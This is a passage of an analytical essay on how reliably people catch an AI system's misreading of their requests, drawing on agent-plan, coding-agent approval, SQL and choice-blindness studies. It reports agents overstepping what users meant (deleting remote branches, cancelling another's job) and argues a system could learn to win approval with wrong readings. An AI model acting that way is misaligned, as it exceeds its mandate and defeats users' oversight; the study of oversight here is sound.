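Formal logic is hard to read, so some of those errors may have little to do with checking itself. A plan in ordinary English should be easier to read. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments on plans covered here. In it, 248 people worked through six everyday requests with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each request and then carried it out in a simulation.

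About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to use them unchanged. Independently of that, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement in enough detail. Three of the original plans scored 5 and three were flawed.

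The trust figures below come from the two groups who could not edit, so everyone judged the same plans. The last two columns compare participants who controlled neither stage with those who controlled both.

| Task | Trusted the original plan | Plan score, original → edited | Correct result, no control | Correct result, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 80–89% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
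| Credit card payment | 79–89% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 90–97% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | 94–97% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 84–87% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 81% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Averaged over tasks and groups, participants trusted the flawed plans as often as the good ones, 87% of the time. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

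That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The question was whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the flawed credit card plan did so in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency exchange is a clearer test because its original plan never produced the right result. The request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out one of them. A tutorial had explained this limit, but a person who only compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing, because the plan included both transactions.

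Seeing the work done made participants more suspicious. Among those who could not edit the exchange plan, only 11 to 20% distrusted the plan, but 44 to 48% distrusted its execution. More than half still trusted the execution even though it had failed to complete the request.

The trip to Japan comes closer to a misreading. The plan was fine, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could approve or correct each action got a correct result 22 to 23% of the time, compared with 6% or less for those who couldn't. Checking helped, but more than three quarters of the people who could correct the trip still ended up with a wrong one. Some of them may have noticed the problem and failed to fix it. But among the participants with no control, whose only job was to judge, at least 60% of those with a wrong result said they trusted the execution.

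On average, editing made the plans worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the exchange plan a little but made all three good plans worse. With the alarm, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. A false rejection usually leads only to another round of checking, but here people's corrections went straight into the work. Being able to edit also made participants less confident in the plans, but no better at telling which ones to trust.

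Most of these errors date from 2023 or 2024, and a current agent would probably not lose a currency transaction this way. People's tendency to trust a tidy plan is less clearly out of date, because newer systems write tidier plans.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

People who use coding agents may face dozens of requests for approval in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the commands are harmless and people are right to approve them, so neither figure measures how often people approve a command they should reject.

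The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the rest approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

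The result is rather striking because the commands were dangerous, not subtly wrong, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Anthropic published the numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, and it did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The testers also had little to lose. The project wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a test environment couldn't come to much harm, since approving the request never ran the dangerous command. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

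Harmful actions also get past manual approval in real use. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is weak because an AI model graded the sessions and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work. Many users also avoid being asked, as 62% have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent to stop asking before it runs shell commands.

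Users may also have to spot a misreading in a command that the agent asks permission to run. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. To catch either mistake, the user would have to notice, amid a run of routine approvals, that one word or job name in the request went beyond what they meant.

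The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them and 3% of its permission requests, so their near-automatic approval of commands doesn't come from a general reluctance to say no. But there is no record of how many of the rejected plans were wrong, or how many wrong plans people accepted.

### Wrong database queries

A database assistant turns a request into a query, so an analyst who knows the query language can inspect how the assistant read the request. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave 26 people queries that AI models had got wrong and asked them to find and repair the errors. The participants ranged from beginners to experienced users of SQL, the standard language for database queries. In 45 minutes they got through an average of 22 queries each, and 56% of their repaired queries were correct.

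The researchers compared four ways of repairing a query. Participants succeeded 55% of the time when they edited the query directly, 56% with a step-by-step explanation, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a chatbot. These differences could easily be due to chance. The difficulty of the query mattered far more, with participants repairing 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones.

The 56% measures repair rather than detection, because a person could fail by never finding the error or by finding it and not being able to fix it. All of the queries were wrong, so the study couldn't measure how often people reject a correct one. Ning and colleagues also left out queries that participants skipped without making any changes (under 10% of the data), and these may include some that people looked at and thought were fine. The result does show that people often can't fix a query even when they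 know for certain that it is wrong. One participant who preferred to work without the tools explained that "most errors can be found at first glance".

A later study, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), used a newer model whose queries might well be right. Twenty people who knew SQL each answered 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Ten used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o, which showed them its query and let them edit it, and ten wrote their own queries. The assistant's users worked faster but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the others. With so few people, that gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and 11 of the assistant group's 65 wrong answers came from one person whose system kept timing out.

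Of the 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the assistant submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. Nobody would have any reason to doubt the number 39. People who wrote their own queries also made errors like this (26 of their 43 wrong answers), so the problem isn't unique to AI.

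The researchers also listened to recordings of participants thinking aloud, including usable recordings from four of the assistant's users. On tasks where these four expressed satisfaction at some point, they got 10 of 23 answers wrong. They were right more often on those tasks than on the others (57% compared with 38%), but the difference could be chance. Signs of confusion may be more useful, as these users were right on 31% of the tasks where they sounded confused and 67% of the others.

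Ipeirotis and Zheng say they cannot tell from their data whether a user would catch a query that is plausible but wrong. The study did not record the queries that the assistant first proposed, so there is no way to know how many errors people corrected before submitting. The 34 plausible wrong answers are only the ones that people submitted, out of an unknown total.

### Checking someone else's goal

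In all of these experiments, participants checked a reading against a goal they had been assigned, whereas a user who makes a vague request checks it against what they want themselves. The results could therefore overstate or understate how often users catch a wrong reading.

Giving participants someone else's goal probably makes people look worse at this than they are in some respects. Participants first had to understand the goal, and some of their mistakes must have come from misunderstanding the function's description or the rules of the game. The analyst who wants to know what the shop earns per day doesn't have to learn that from a sheet of instructions. People also care more about their own projects than about a stranger's TV repair. This may partly explain why users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, while participants who couldn't edit plans in the study by He and colleagues distrusted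 only 13%. The two figures aren't really comparable, because a user may reject a coding plan just to request a small change, but they are consistent with people being more demanding when the goal is their own.

In other respects the experiments were easier than real life. The programmers could compare the assertion with a written description and a working function. The database users had even more help, because their questions came with hints that named the columns and operations to use, sometimes in something close to SQL. An analyst who has typed "the average rental price per day" has no fuller version of the request to compare with the answer. If it never occurred to them that there were two ways to average, they may not have decided which one they want until someone asks.

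Experiments that need a clear right answer also exclude the most relevant cases. Kaufman and colleagues removed three functions from their experiment because the originals were ambiguous. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means the experiment tests whether people can spot departures from a clear standard, which vague requests don't provide.

Participants in most of the experiments also knew they were there to find mistakes, and mistakes were common. A user in the middle of a project wants to keep working and may not have seen a wrong reading all week. The testers in Anthropic's study didn't know what it was measuring, and they caught a far smaller share of bad commands than the programmers did of bad assertions. The tasks differ too much to say how much of that gap comes from not knowing what to look for.

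An assigned goal also stays the same while the person checks the reading. Someone with a half-formed wish might see a reading, like it, and decide it is what they had wanted all along. They might also reject a reading that fits everything they had in mind, because seeing it makes them want something different. It would be odd to call the first a false acceptance or the second a false rejection, and experiments with assigned goals can't measure how often either happens.

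These biases needn't cancel out, because they affect different requests. The experiments probably exaggerate the risk when a person has a definite preference and just didn't mention it, since someone who wanted a casual email will usually notice that the draft is stiff. They probably understate it for choices the person never considered, such as how to handle ties and duplicate records or which method of averaging to use.

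A better test would start with people's own requests. Participants could privately write down what they wanted in as much detail as possible, send the system only a short version, and then check a reading that contradicts one of the details. Researchers could then ask about choices the participants hadn't written down. None of the experiments here did this, so their error rates apply most safely to people who already have a clear standard to check against.

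## What does a user's yes prove?

The experiments above measured how often people accept right and wrong readings. Someone relying on a user's approval needs to know how likely an accepted reading is to be wrong, which also depends on how often the system misreads requests.

Let *q* be the share of proposed readings that are wrong, *a* the rate at which the user accepts right readings, and *b* the rate at which the user accepts wrong ones. Out of all proposals, a share *q* × *b* is wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − *q*) × *a* is right and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted reading is wrong:

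*q*/(1 − *q*) × *b*/*a*

The first factor is the odds of a misreading before the user looked, and the second is how much the yes changes those odds. The examples below use *a* = 0.74 and *b* = 0.51, the values for the programmers who judged AI-written assertions. These values illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for vague requests.

Suppose the system proposes 1,000 readings and 20% are wrong. The user accepts 592 of the 800 right ones and 102 of the 200 wrong ones, so 14.7% of the accepted readings are wrong. If half the proposals are wrong, about 41% of the accepted readings are wrong. In both cases, a yes cuts the odds of a misreading by only 31%.

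A user's no is also weak evidence, because 208 of the 306 readings the user rejects are right. Compared with approving everything, the check stops 98 wrong readings but also blocks those 208 right ones, so it is worth having only if accepting a wrong reading does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is surely true of deleting files, but it may not be true of choosing a restaurant.

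*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for automatic checkers of mathematical reasoning, assuming for simplicity that the checker accepts every right answer. An answer that passes the checker is more likely to be wrong if it comes from a weaker model.

All this assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same when *q* changes, and they probably don't. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The rarer the cancerous cells were, the larger the share of them the students missed. When only 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion. About half of the programmers' assertions were wrong, so their figure of 0.51 may be too low for a system that misreads one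 request in five, and even further off for one that misreads one in fifty.

### Asking again until the user agrees

Suppose that after each rejection the system produces a new reading, independent of the last, and the user judges it without being influenced by earlier rounds. Each round then has a 59.2% chance of ending with a correct reading accepted, a 10.2% chance of ending with a wrong one accepted, and a 30.6% chance of leading to another round. The ratio between the first two chances is the same in every round, so 14.7% of accepted readings are wrong regardless of the number of rounds.

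Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version for AI systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that a checker has accepted. Write *s* for the overall chance that the user accepts a proposal, here 0.694. The chance of having accepted a right reading within *N* rounds is then

(1 − *q*)*a*/*s* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of accepted readings that are right, which doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the user has accepted a reading, which rises from 69% after one round to 97% after three. Over the same rounds, the share of all requests that end in a false acceptance rises from 10.2% to 14.3%, because fewer requests end without an accepted reading.

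In practice, later rounds can be worse than the first because requests differ in difficulty. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

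The effect can be large. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, and the system misreads 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, so that it still misreads 20% overall. Of the readings users accept in the first round, 14.7% are wrong, as before. That share rises to 20% in the second round and 27% in the third.

More rounds make an accepted reading more reliable only if the system's next proposal improves after a rejection. Even then, they can't correct the 102 wrong readings the user approved in the first round, because those requests never reach a second. If a system worked out exactly what the user wanted from a single rejection and kept proposing it until the user agreed, 10.2% of its accepted readings would still be wrong.

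A rejection can also make the next proposal worse. Suppose a request has just two readings, like the one about rental prices, and the system switches to the other whenever the user says no. After the 208 false rejections it offers the wrong reading, and the user accepts it 106 times. After the 98 correct rejections it offers the right one, and the user accepts it about 73 times. Over the two rounds, 24% of the accepted readings are wrong, which is worse than the 20% the user would have got by not checking. (A real analyst who saw both figures might well compare them and go back to the first, which this calculation doesn't allow for.)

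### Checking the same reading twice

A second check of the same reading helps if it is independent of the first. It multiplies the odds that the reading is wrong by *b*/*a* again, so the share of wrong readings falls from 14.7% among those that pass one check to 10.6% among those that pass both. However, only 438 of the 800 right readings pass both. Getting the share below 1% would take nine independent checks, and 93% of right readings would fail at least one of them.

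An independent second check is hard to get. An analyst who never thought of the second way to average won't think of it by rereading the answer, and a colleague with the same training may not either. The value of the second check depends on how many wrong readings it accepts after they have passed the first. If it accepts 65% of them instead of 51%, the final share of wrong readings is 13.1%. If it accepts more than 74%, it raises that share, because it then rejects a larger proportion of right readings than of wrong ones.

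AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

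Majority votes have the same weakness. Under Iyengar's condition, adding votes makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. Human crowds can fail too, because voting makes a mistake more likely when most people make it. Epping and colleagues found that at the 10% rate, individual students missed about half the cancerous cells, and a majority of seven missed even more.

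### Narrowing down by questions

Yes-or-no questions seem much more efficient than proposing complete readings one at a time. A set of *k* answers can form 2^*k* patterns, so it can separate at most 2^*k* readings. Five questions could pick out one reading from 32, which is enough for a database request that leaves five two-way choices open.

If a user answers each of five questions wrongly 10% of the time, all five answers are right only 59% of the time (0.9^5). A system that reads the whole request correctly 80% of the time without asking must be right about 96% of the time on each choice, assuming the choices are equally hard and independent. Replacing its guesses with the user's answers would lower its accuracy on the whole request from 80% to 59%. So questions help on choices where the system is less reliable than the user, or where it weighs the user's answer against its own guess.

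Wrong answers also increase the number of questions needed. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) studies how to find a target among *n* possibilities when each answer is wrong with probability *p*. Its methods give every possibility a weight and adjust the weights after each answer, so one wrong answer doesn't eliminate the target. Each answer carries 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With 10% errors, this is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. The search takes roughly log₂ *n*/(1 − *H*(*p*)) questions, which is 9.4 for 32 possible readings of a request, plus more if the system needs to be very sure.

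Here too the errors have to be independent. Asking each of the five questions three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of getting all five right to 87%. But a user who has misunderstood a question will probably give the same wrong answer all three times, which leaves the chance at 59%. The user also has to have an answer to give, and the right reading has to be among those the system is considering. No sequence of answers can find a reading that isn't on the list. (Choosing good questions is a separate problem.)

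Answering questions may change how carefully the user checks the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In the smart lock task, the buyer needed the lock installed within a week, and a question might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves.

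People who had answered questions spent less time on the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. Some of that is reasonable, because the recommendations they received reflected their answers. But they were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision they had answered a question about. They could see that the system had followed their preference, and seem to have checked the requirement next to it less carefully.

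### Telling readings apart, and being lenient

A high *b* can mean that the user can't tell right readings from wrong ones, or that they can to some extent but approve anything that isn't clearly bad. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that each reading gives the user an impression of how well it fits. Right readings make a better impression on average, but some wrong readings make a better impression than some right ones. The user accepts any reading that seems to fit well enough, and a lenient user sets that threshold low.

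The ability to discriminate is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong readings in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the programmers' figures, *d′* = 0.643 − 0.025, or about 0.62. A user who was guessing would have a *d′* of 0. The threshold, −(*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*))/2, is −0.33, and a negative value means the programmers leaned towards accepting.

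The table first compares checkers with the same *d′* (0.62) but different thresholds, then adds one that discriminates much better and has no bias toward yes or no. Each checker judges 1,000 readings, 200 of which are wrong.

| Checker | Right readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | Accepted readings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient, *d′* = 0.62 | 93% | 80% | 18% |
| Programmers' figures, *d′* = 0.62 | 74% | 51% | 15% |
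| Strict, *d′* = 0.62 | 41% | 20% | 11% |
| Neutral, *d′* = 2 | 84% | 16% | 4.5% |

Telling users to be more careful may move them from the second row to the third, where they reject more than half of the correct readings for a fairly small gain. Reaching the last row would require making wrong readings easier to recognise.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues for studying human oversight in these terms because features of the task, the system and the person can affect either quantity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies which report only accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss a shift in the threshold. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leniency, or accepting more advice, improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the AI is less accurate.

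The formula for *d′* assumes normal curves with equal spread, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to check this. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to make *d′* look smaller than it is for a typical person. The bigger problem is pooling different readings. Nearly everyone Kaufman and Murali tested accepted the wrong assertion about the function "common", so a yes there would reduce a 20% chance of error only to 19.6%. A yes would be nearly as uninformative on the function about matching parentheses, where the programmers rejected most assertions, right or wrong. But on "any_int", where the wrong assertion plainly left out a condition, they accepted 82% of right assertions and 25% of wrong ones, so a yes would cut the chance of error from 20% to 7%. These figures rest on few judgements, but they suggest that the average of 14.7% combines some approvals that are quite informative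 with others that are almost uninformative.

### When the system learns what people accept

Because *b* is an average over the wrong readings a system proposes, it can rise even when users don't change. Suppose users accept 90% of subtly wrong readings and 12% of crude ones, and the system's 200 misreadings are half of each kind. That gives the familiar *b* of 0.51. A better model that reads the crude cases correctly makes half as many misreadings, but the number that users approve falls only from 102 to 90, because users were already catching most of the crude ones. *b* rises to 0.90, and an accepted reading is now slightly more likely to be wrong than an unchecked one (11.9% compared with 10%).

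Automatic checks have a similar problem. Iyengar found that wrong programs pass tests more often when a more capable model wrote them. The stronger model's programs can still be the safer choice, because fewer of them are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that pass the tests, those from weaker models are more often wrong.

A yes becomes weaker evidence that a reading is right if the system gets better at winning approval without getting better at reading requests. Suppose it still misreads 20% of requests, but learns which wrong readings users accept and proposes those. Once *b*, the share of wrong readings that users accept, reaches 0.74, it equals *a*, the share of right readings they accept. Then 20% of accepted readings are wrong, and a yes carries no information. If *b* rises to 0.90, the figure is 23%, and a yes is evidence against the reading. Experiments would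 have to show whether training on human approval has this effect, but a developer who tracked only approvals would have trouble noticing it, because the share of proposals that users accept rises from 69% to 74% as *b* goes from 0.51 to 0.74, which looks like progress.

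## Why do people accept a reading that was not theirs?

The bias towards yes in the checking experiments could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. People may think their request was clear and see little need to check the reading. They may check only for signs that it fits. They may lose track of what they asked for. Or what they wanted may have been too vague for any reading to contradict.

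### Thinking the request was clear

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) tested how well people can tell whether a listener has understood them. In each of 40 pairs of people, mostly students, one person read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey the meaning the researchers had assigned to each. For example, "Angela shot the man with the gun" can mean that Angela had the gun or that the man did. After each sentence, the speaker turned away and guessed whether the listener had understood.

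The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. They felt understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had the wrong meaning, and misunderstood in only 12% of the cases where the listener had the right one. They made these errors even though they knew that every sentence was ambiguous. The newspaper and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both present the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but the other figures imply a share of about 25%.

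Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings, heard recordings of the speakers and guessed that the speakers' listeners had understood 56% of the time, which is slightly too low. So knowing the meaning isn't enough to make a sentence seem clear. Keysar and Henly think speakers overrate the cues they put in themselves, such as a pause before "with the gun". If so, the checking experiments may have missed this source of error. Like the 37 people, their participants knew the goal but hadn't written the request.

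*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) found a larger gap among 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, using phrases that each had four possible meanings. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time. Speakers thought the figure was 70%, and listeners thought it was 85%. In 61% of cases both people believed they had succeeded, and about half the time they were both wrong. Americans who knew no Chinese then heard the recordings. They thought they were right 65% of the time but were right 35% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

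The listeners' overconfidence matters because a user who reads a system's restatement becomes the listener, and the restatement can be ambiguous too. The same paper describes a man named Y. Bassok booking a ticket by phone. When the agent asked for his first initial and last name, he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He noticed the mistake, explained that the letter was his initial, and spelled out his surname. She took the final "O, K" to mean "okay" and issued the ticket to Y. Bass.

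Neither experiment let the listener ask a question, which is how people normally clear up such confusions. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research that found a repair about every 1.4 minutes in ordinary conversation. It also cites a 2016 study in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. That study predates modern chatbots, so habits may have changed.

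An illusion of clarity can explain why users don't look for a misreading, but not why the programmers who judged AI-written assertions accepted half of the wrong ones even though they were looking for mistakes.

### Looking for signs that the reading fits

One theory is that people have to accept a claim, at least briefly, to understand it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in 1990 by teaching people the supposed meanings of foreign words, such as "a monishna is a star", and telling them afterward whether each statement was true or false. Sometimes another task interrupted them just as they learned the answer. Interrupted participants later tended to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. Gilbert concluded that belief comes automatically and that rejecting a claim takes further effort, which a distracted person may not make.

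Critics have narrowed this claim. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found that the effect disappeared for statements that would tell people something useful if they were false. Tobias Richter and colleagues reported in 2009 that readers who know something about the subject reject false statements quickly, even when distracted. The person who made a request usually knows it best, so they should reject a crude misreading at once. Gilbert's effect is more plausible for details the person has no ready opinion about, such as how a query handles ties.

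Another explanation is that people often test an idea by looking for evidence that fits it. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, participants were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "numbers going up by two" and tested it with sets such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter kept saying yes, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one.

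Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases where you expect a yes is often the best way to discover that you are wrong, though psychologists had long treated it as an error of reasoning. The strategy fails in Wason's task only because every set of numbers that fits the narrow guess also fits the broader rule.

Their argument helps predict which misreadings people will miss. Suppose someone asks for quiet restaurants and the system, judging by size, lists five small ones. Phoning those five is a sensible check that will reveal any noisy ones, but it won't reveal a large, quiet restaurant that the system left out. The programmers who tried the wrong assertion for "common" on ordinary lists had the same problem, because the right and wrong versions give the same result on those lists.

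### Losing track of one's own choice

People can also accept something that contradicts a choice they have just made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

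Participants chose between faces, and when the face they had chosen was swapped for another, they noticed at the time in only 13% of 354 cases. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. Including swaps that people claimed in later interviews to have noticed raises the overall total only to 26%. They explained their choice of the swapped faces in as much detail and with as much confidence as their actual choices, and some mentioned features that only the swapped face had. The researchers named this *choice blindness*. When they described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the swap.

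Attractiveness is a matter of taste, and the choice had no consequences. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the trick on moral and political opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a clipboard. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want to permit it. Participants read the altered statements aloud, and the experimenter stated the position their ratings now implied and asked them to explain it.

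Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. They noticed reversals somewhat more often when their opinions were stronger, but still missed 31% of those where they had given the most extreme rating possible. Those who objected usually blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Detection rates in later studies vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Participants caught 40.5% of altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, they corrected 61% of altered answers, though 72% of participants missed at least one of three. Usually some people notice a swap, but a large share of swaps goes uncorrected.

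### Does silence mean that people noticed nothing?

A participant who says nothing may have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and questioning them afterwards. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the computer showed them the wrong picture on 8 of 30 trials.

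Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants correctly picked out 84%. They caught 92% of the swaps at one stage or the other. Ten people had reported no swaps during the experiment, yet afterwards they identified an average of 6.7 of the 8. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choices they hadn't made.

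People may have inferred some of the swaps they identified later, without having noticed them at the time. Someone who remembers which picture appeared, and sees that they prefer the other one, can work out that there was a swap. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers explained anything. Their pupils also widened on swaps that they didn't report at the time. Their pupils didn't widen significantly on the swaps they never reported, but with only 16 such trials, an effect would have been hard to detect.

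Johansson answered this objection in 2005, telling the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled out the possibility that people were merely afraid to speak up. Hall and colleagues likewise cite their participants' surprise on learning about the trick. Both sides may be right about their own experiments. A card trick gives people little reason to suspect anything, whereas a computer that shows the wrong picture eight times looks faulty. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so at least part of the silence depends on how much people trust the experimenter.

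A person may fail to notice that an AI system has misread their request, or may notice and blame their own typing. The system gets no correction in either case, but the remedies differ. Someone who didn't notice needs to be shown the difference between what they meant and how the system read it. Someone who blamed their typing needs a reason to think the system could be at fault, and a fluent, usually correct assistant gives them few.

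Caring about the outcome seems to help less than one would hope. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning money for good choices, and it made no significant difference. Nor did personal relevance in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, where adolescents caught about 10% of swaps at the time and claimed over half afterwards. However, Johansson and colleagues concede that most people would have spotted the swapped faces immediately if their task had been to look for swaps. Choice blindness therefore says more about users who glance at a result and carry on than about users checking a reading closely. (In 2026, researchers tried a similar swap on people who rate AI outputs.)

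The participants in all these experiments had made a definite choice they could remember, but someone who asks for "a relaxing trip" may not have made one.

### Wishes that form during the asking

Economists used to assume that people have preferences and that asking reveals them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
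- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that careless experiments had produced this result, but they found it again with real money at stake.

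In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic drew the general conclusion that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that the question affects what they prefer. For example, pricing a bet draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. On this account, a system that shows someone a proposed reading of their request helps form the wish it will then use to judge that reading.

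The opposing view is that people have fairly stable preferences and report them badly. Plott argued in 1996 that practice and real consequences gradually bring out preferences people already had. James Cox and Grether provided some support that year when they found that the reversals largely disappeared after several rounds of bidding in a market. People are also often simply inconsistent. In a 1994 study, John Hey and Chris Orme gave people the same choices between gambles twice, and about a quarter of the answers changed.

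Random error can't explain the 1971 result by itself, because people who made random mistakes would sometimes price the bets in line with their choices. The market result shows that preferences can become stable with practice, but the repeated bidding might have created those preferences. In 2008, Itamar Simonson suggested a position between the two, arguing that people can be disposed to like something long before they come across it, without being able to describe it. That fits the essay writer in Kim and colleagues' example, who rejected three drafts before recognising the tone they wanted, whereas a writer with no such disposition might have accepted any draft.

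Choice blindness experiments provide some of the best evidence that accepting a wrong answer can change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that immediately after a swap, people come to like the swapped option more. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *How to change the opinion on opinion change* describes an experiment in which researchers altered people's answers to political questions. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. Across both groups, participants corrected half of the altered answers. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, reported that opinions moved towards the false answers and that the change lasted at least a week. The change was considerably larger among participants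 who had argued for the false answers.

Asking users to explain why a reading is right could make them adopt it, even if the question is meant to make them check it.

### What would make the reading wrong?

If a person had not decided what they wanted and adopts the system's reading, it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong. The answer depends on which of at least three standards is used: what the person had in mind when they asked, what they would endorse on reflection, or what they are content with after seeing the results.

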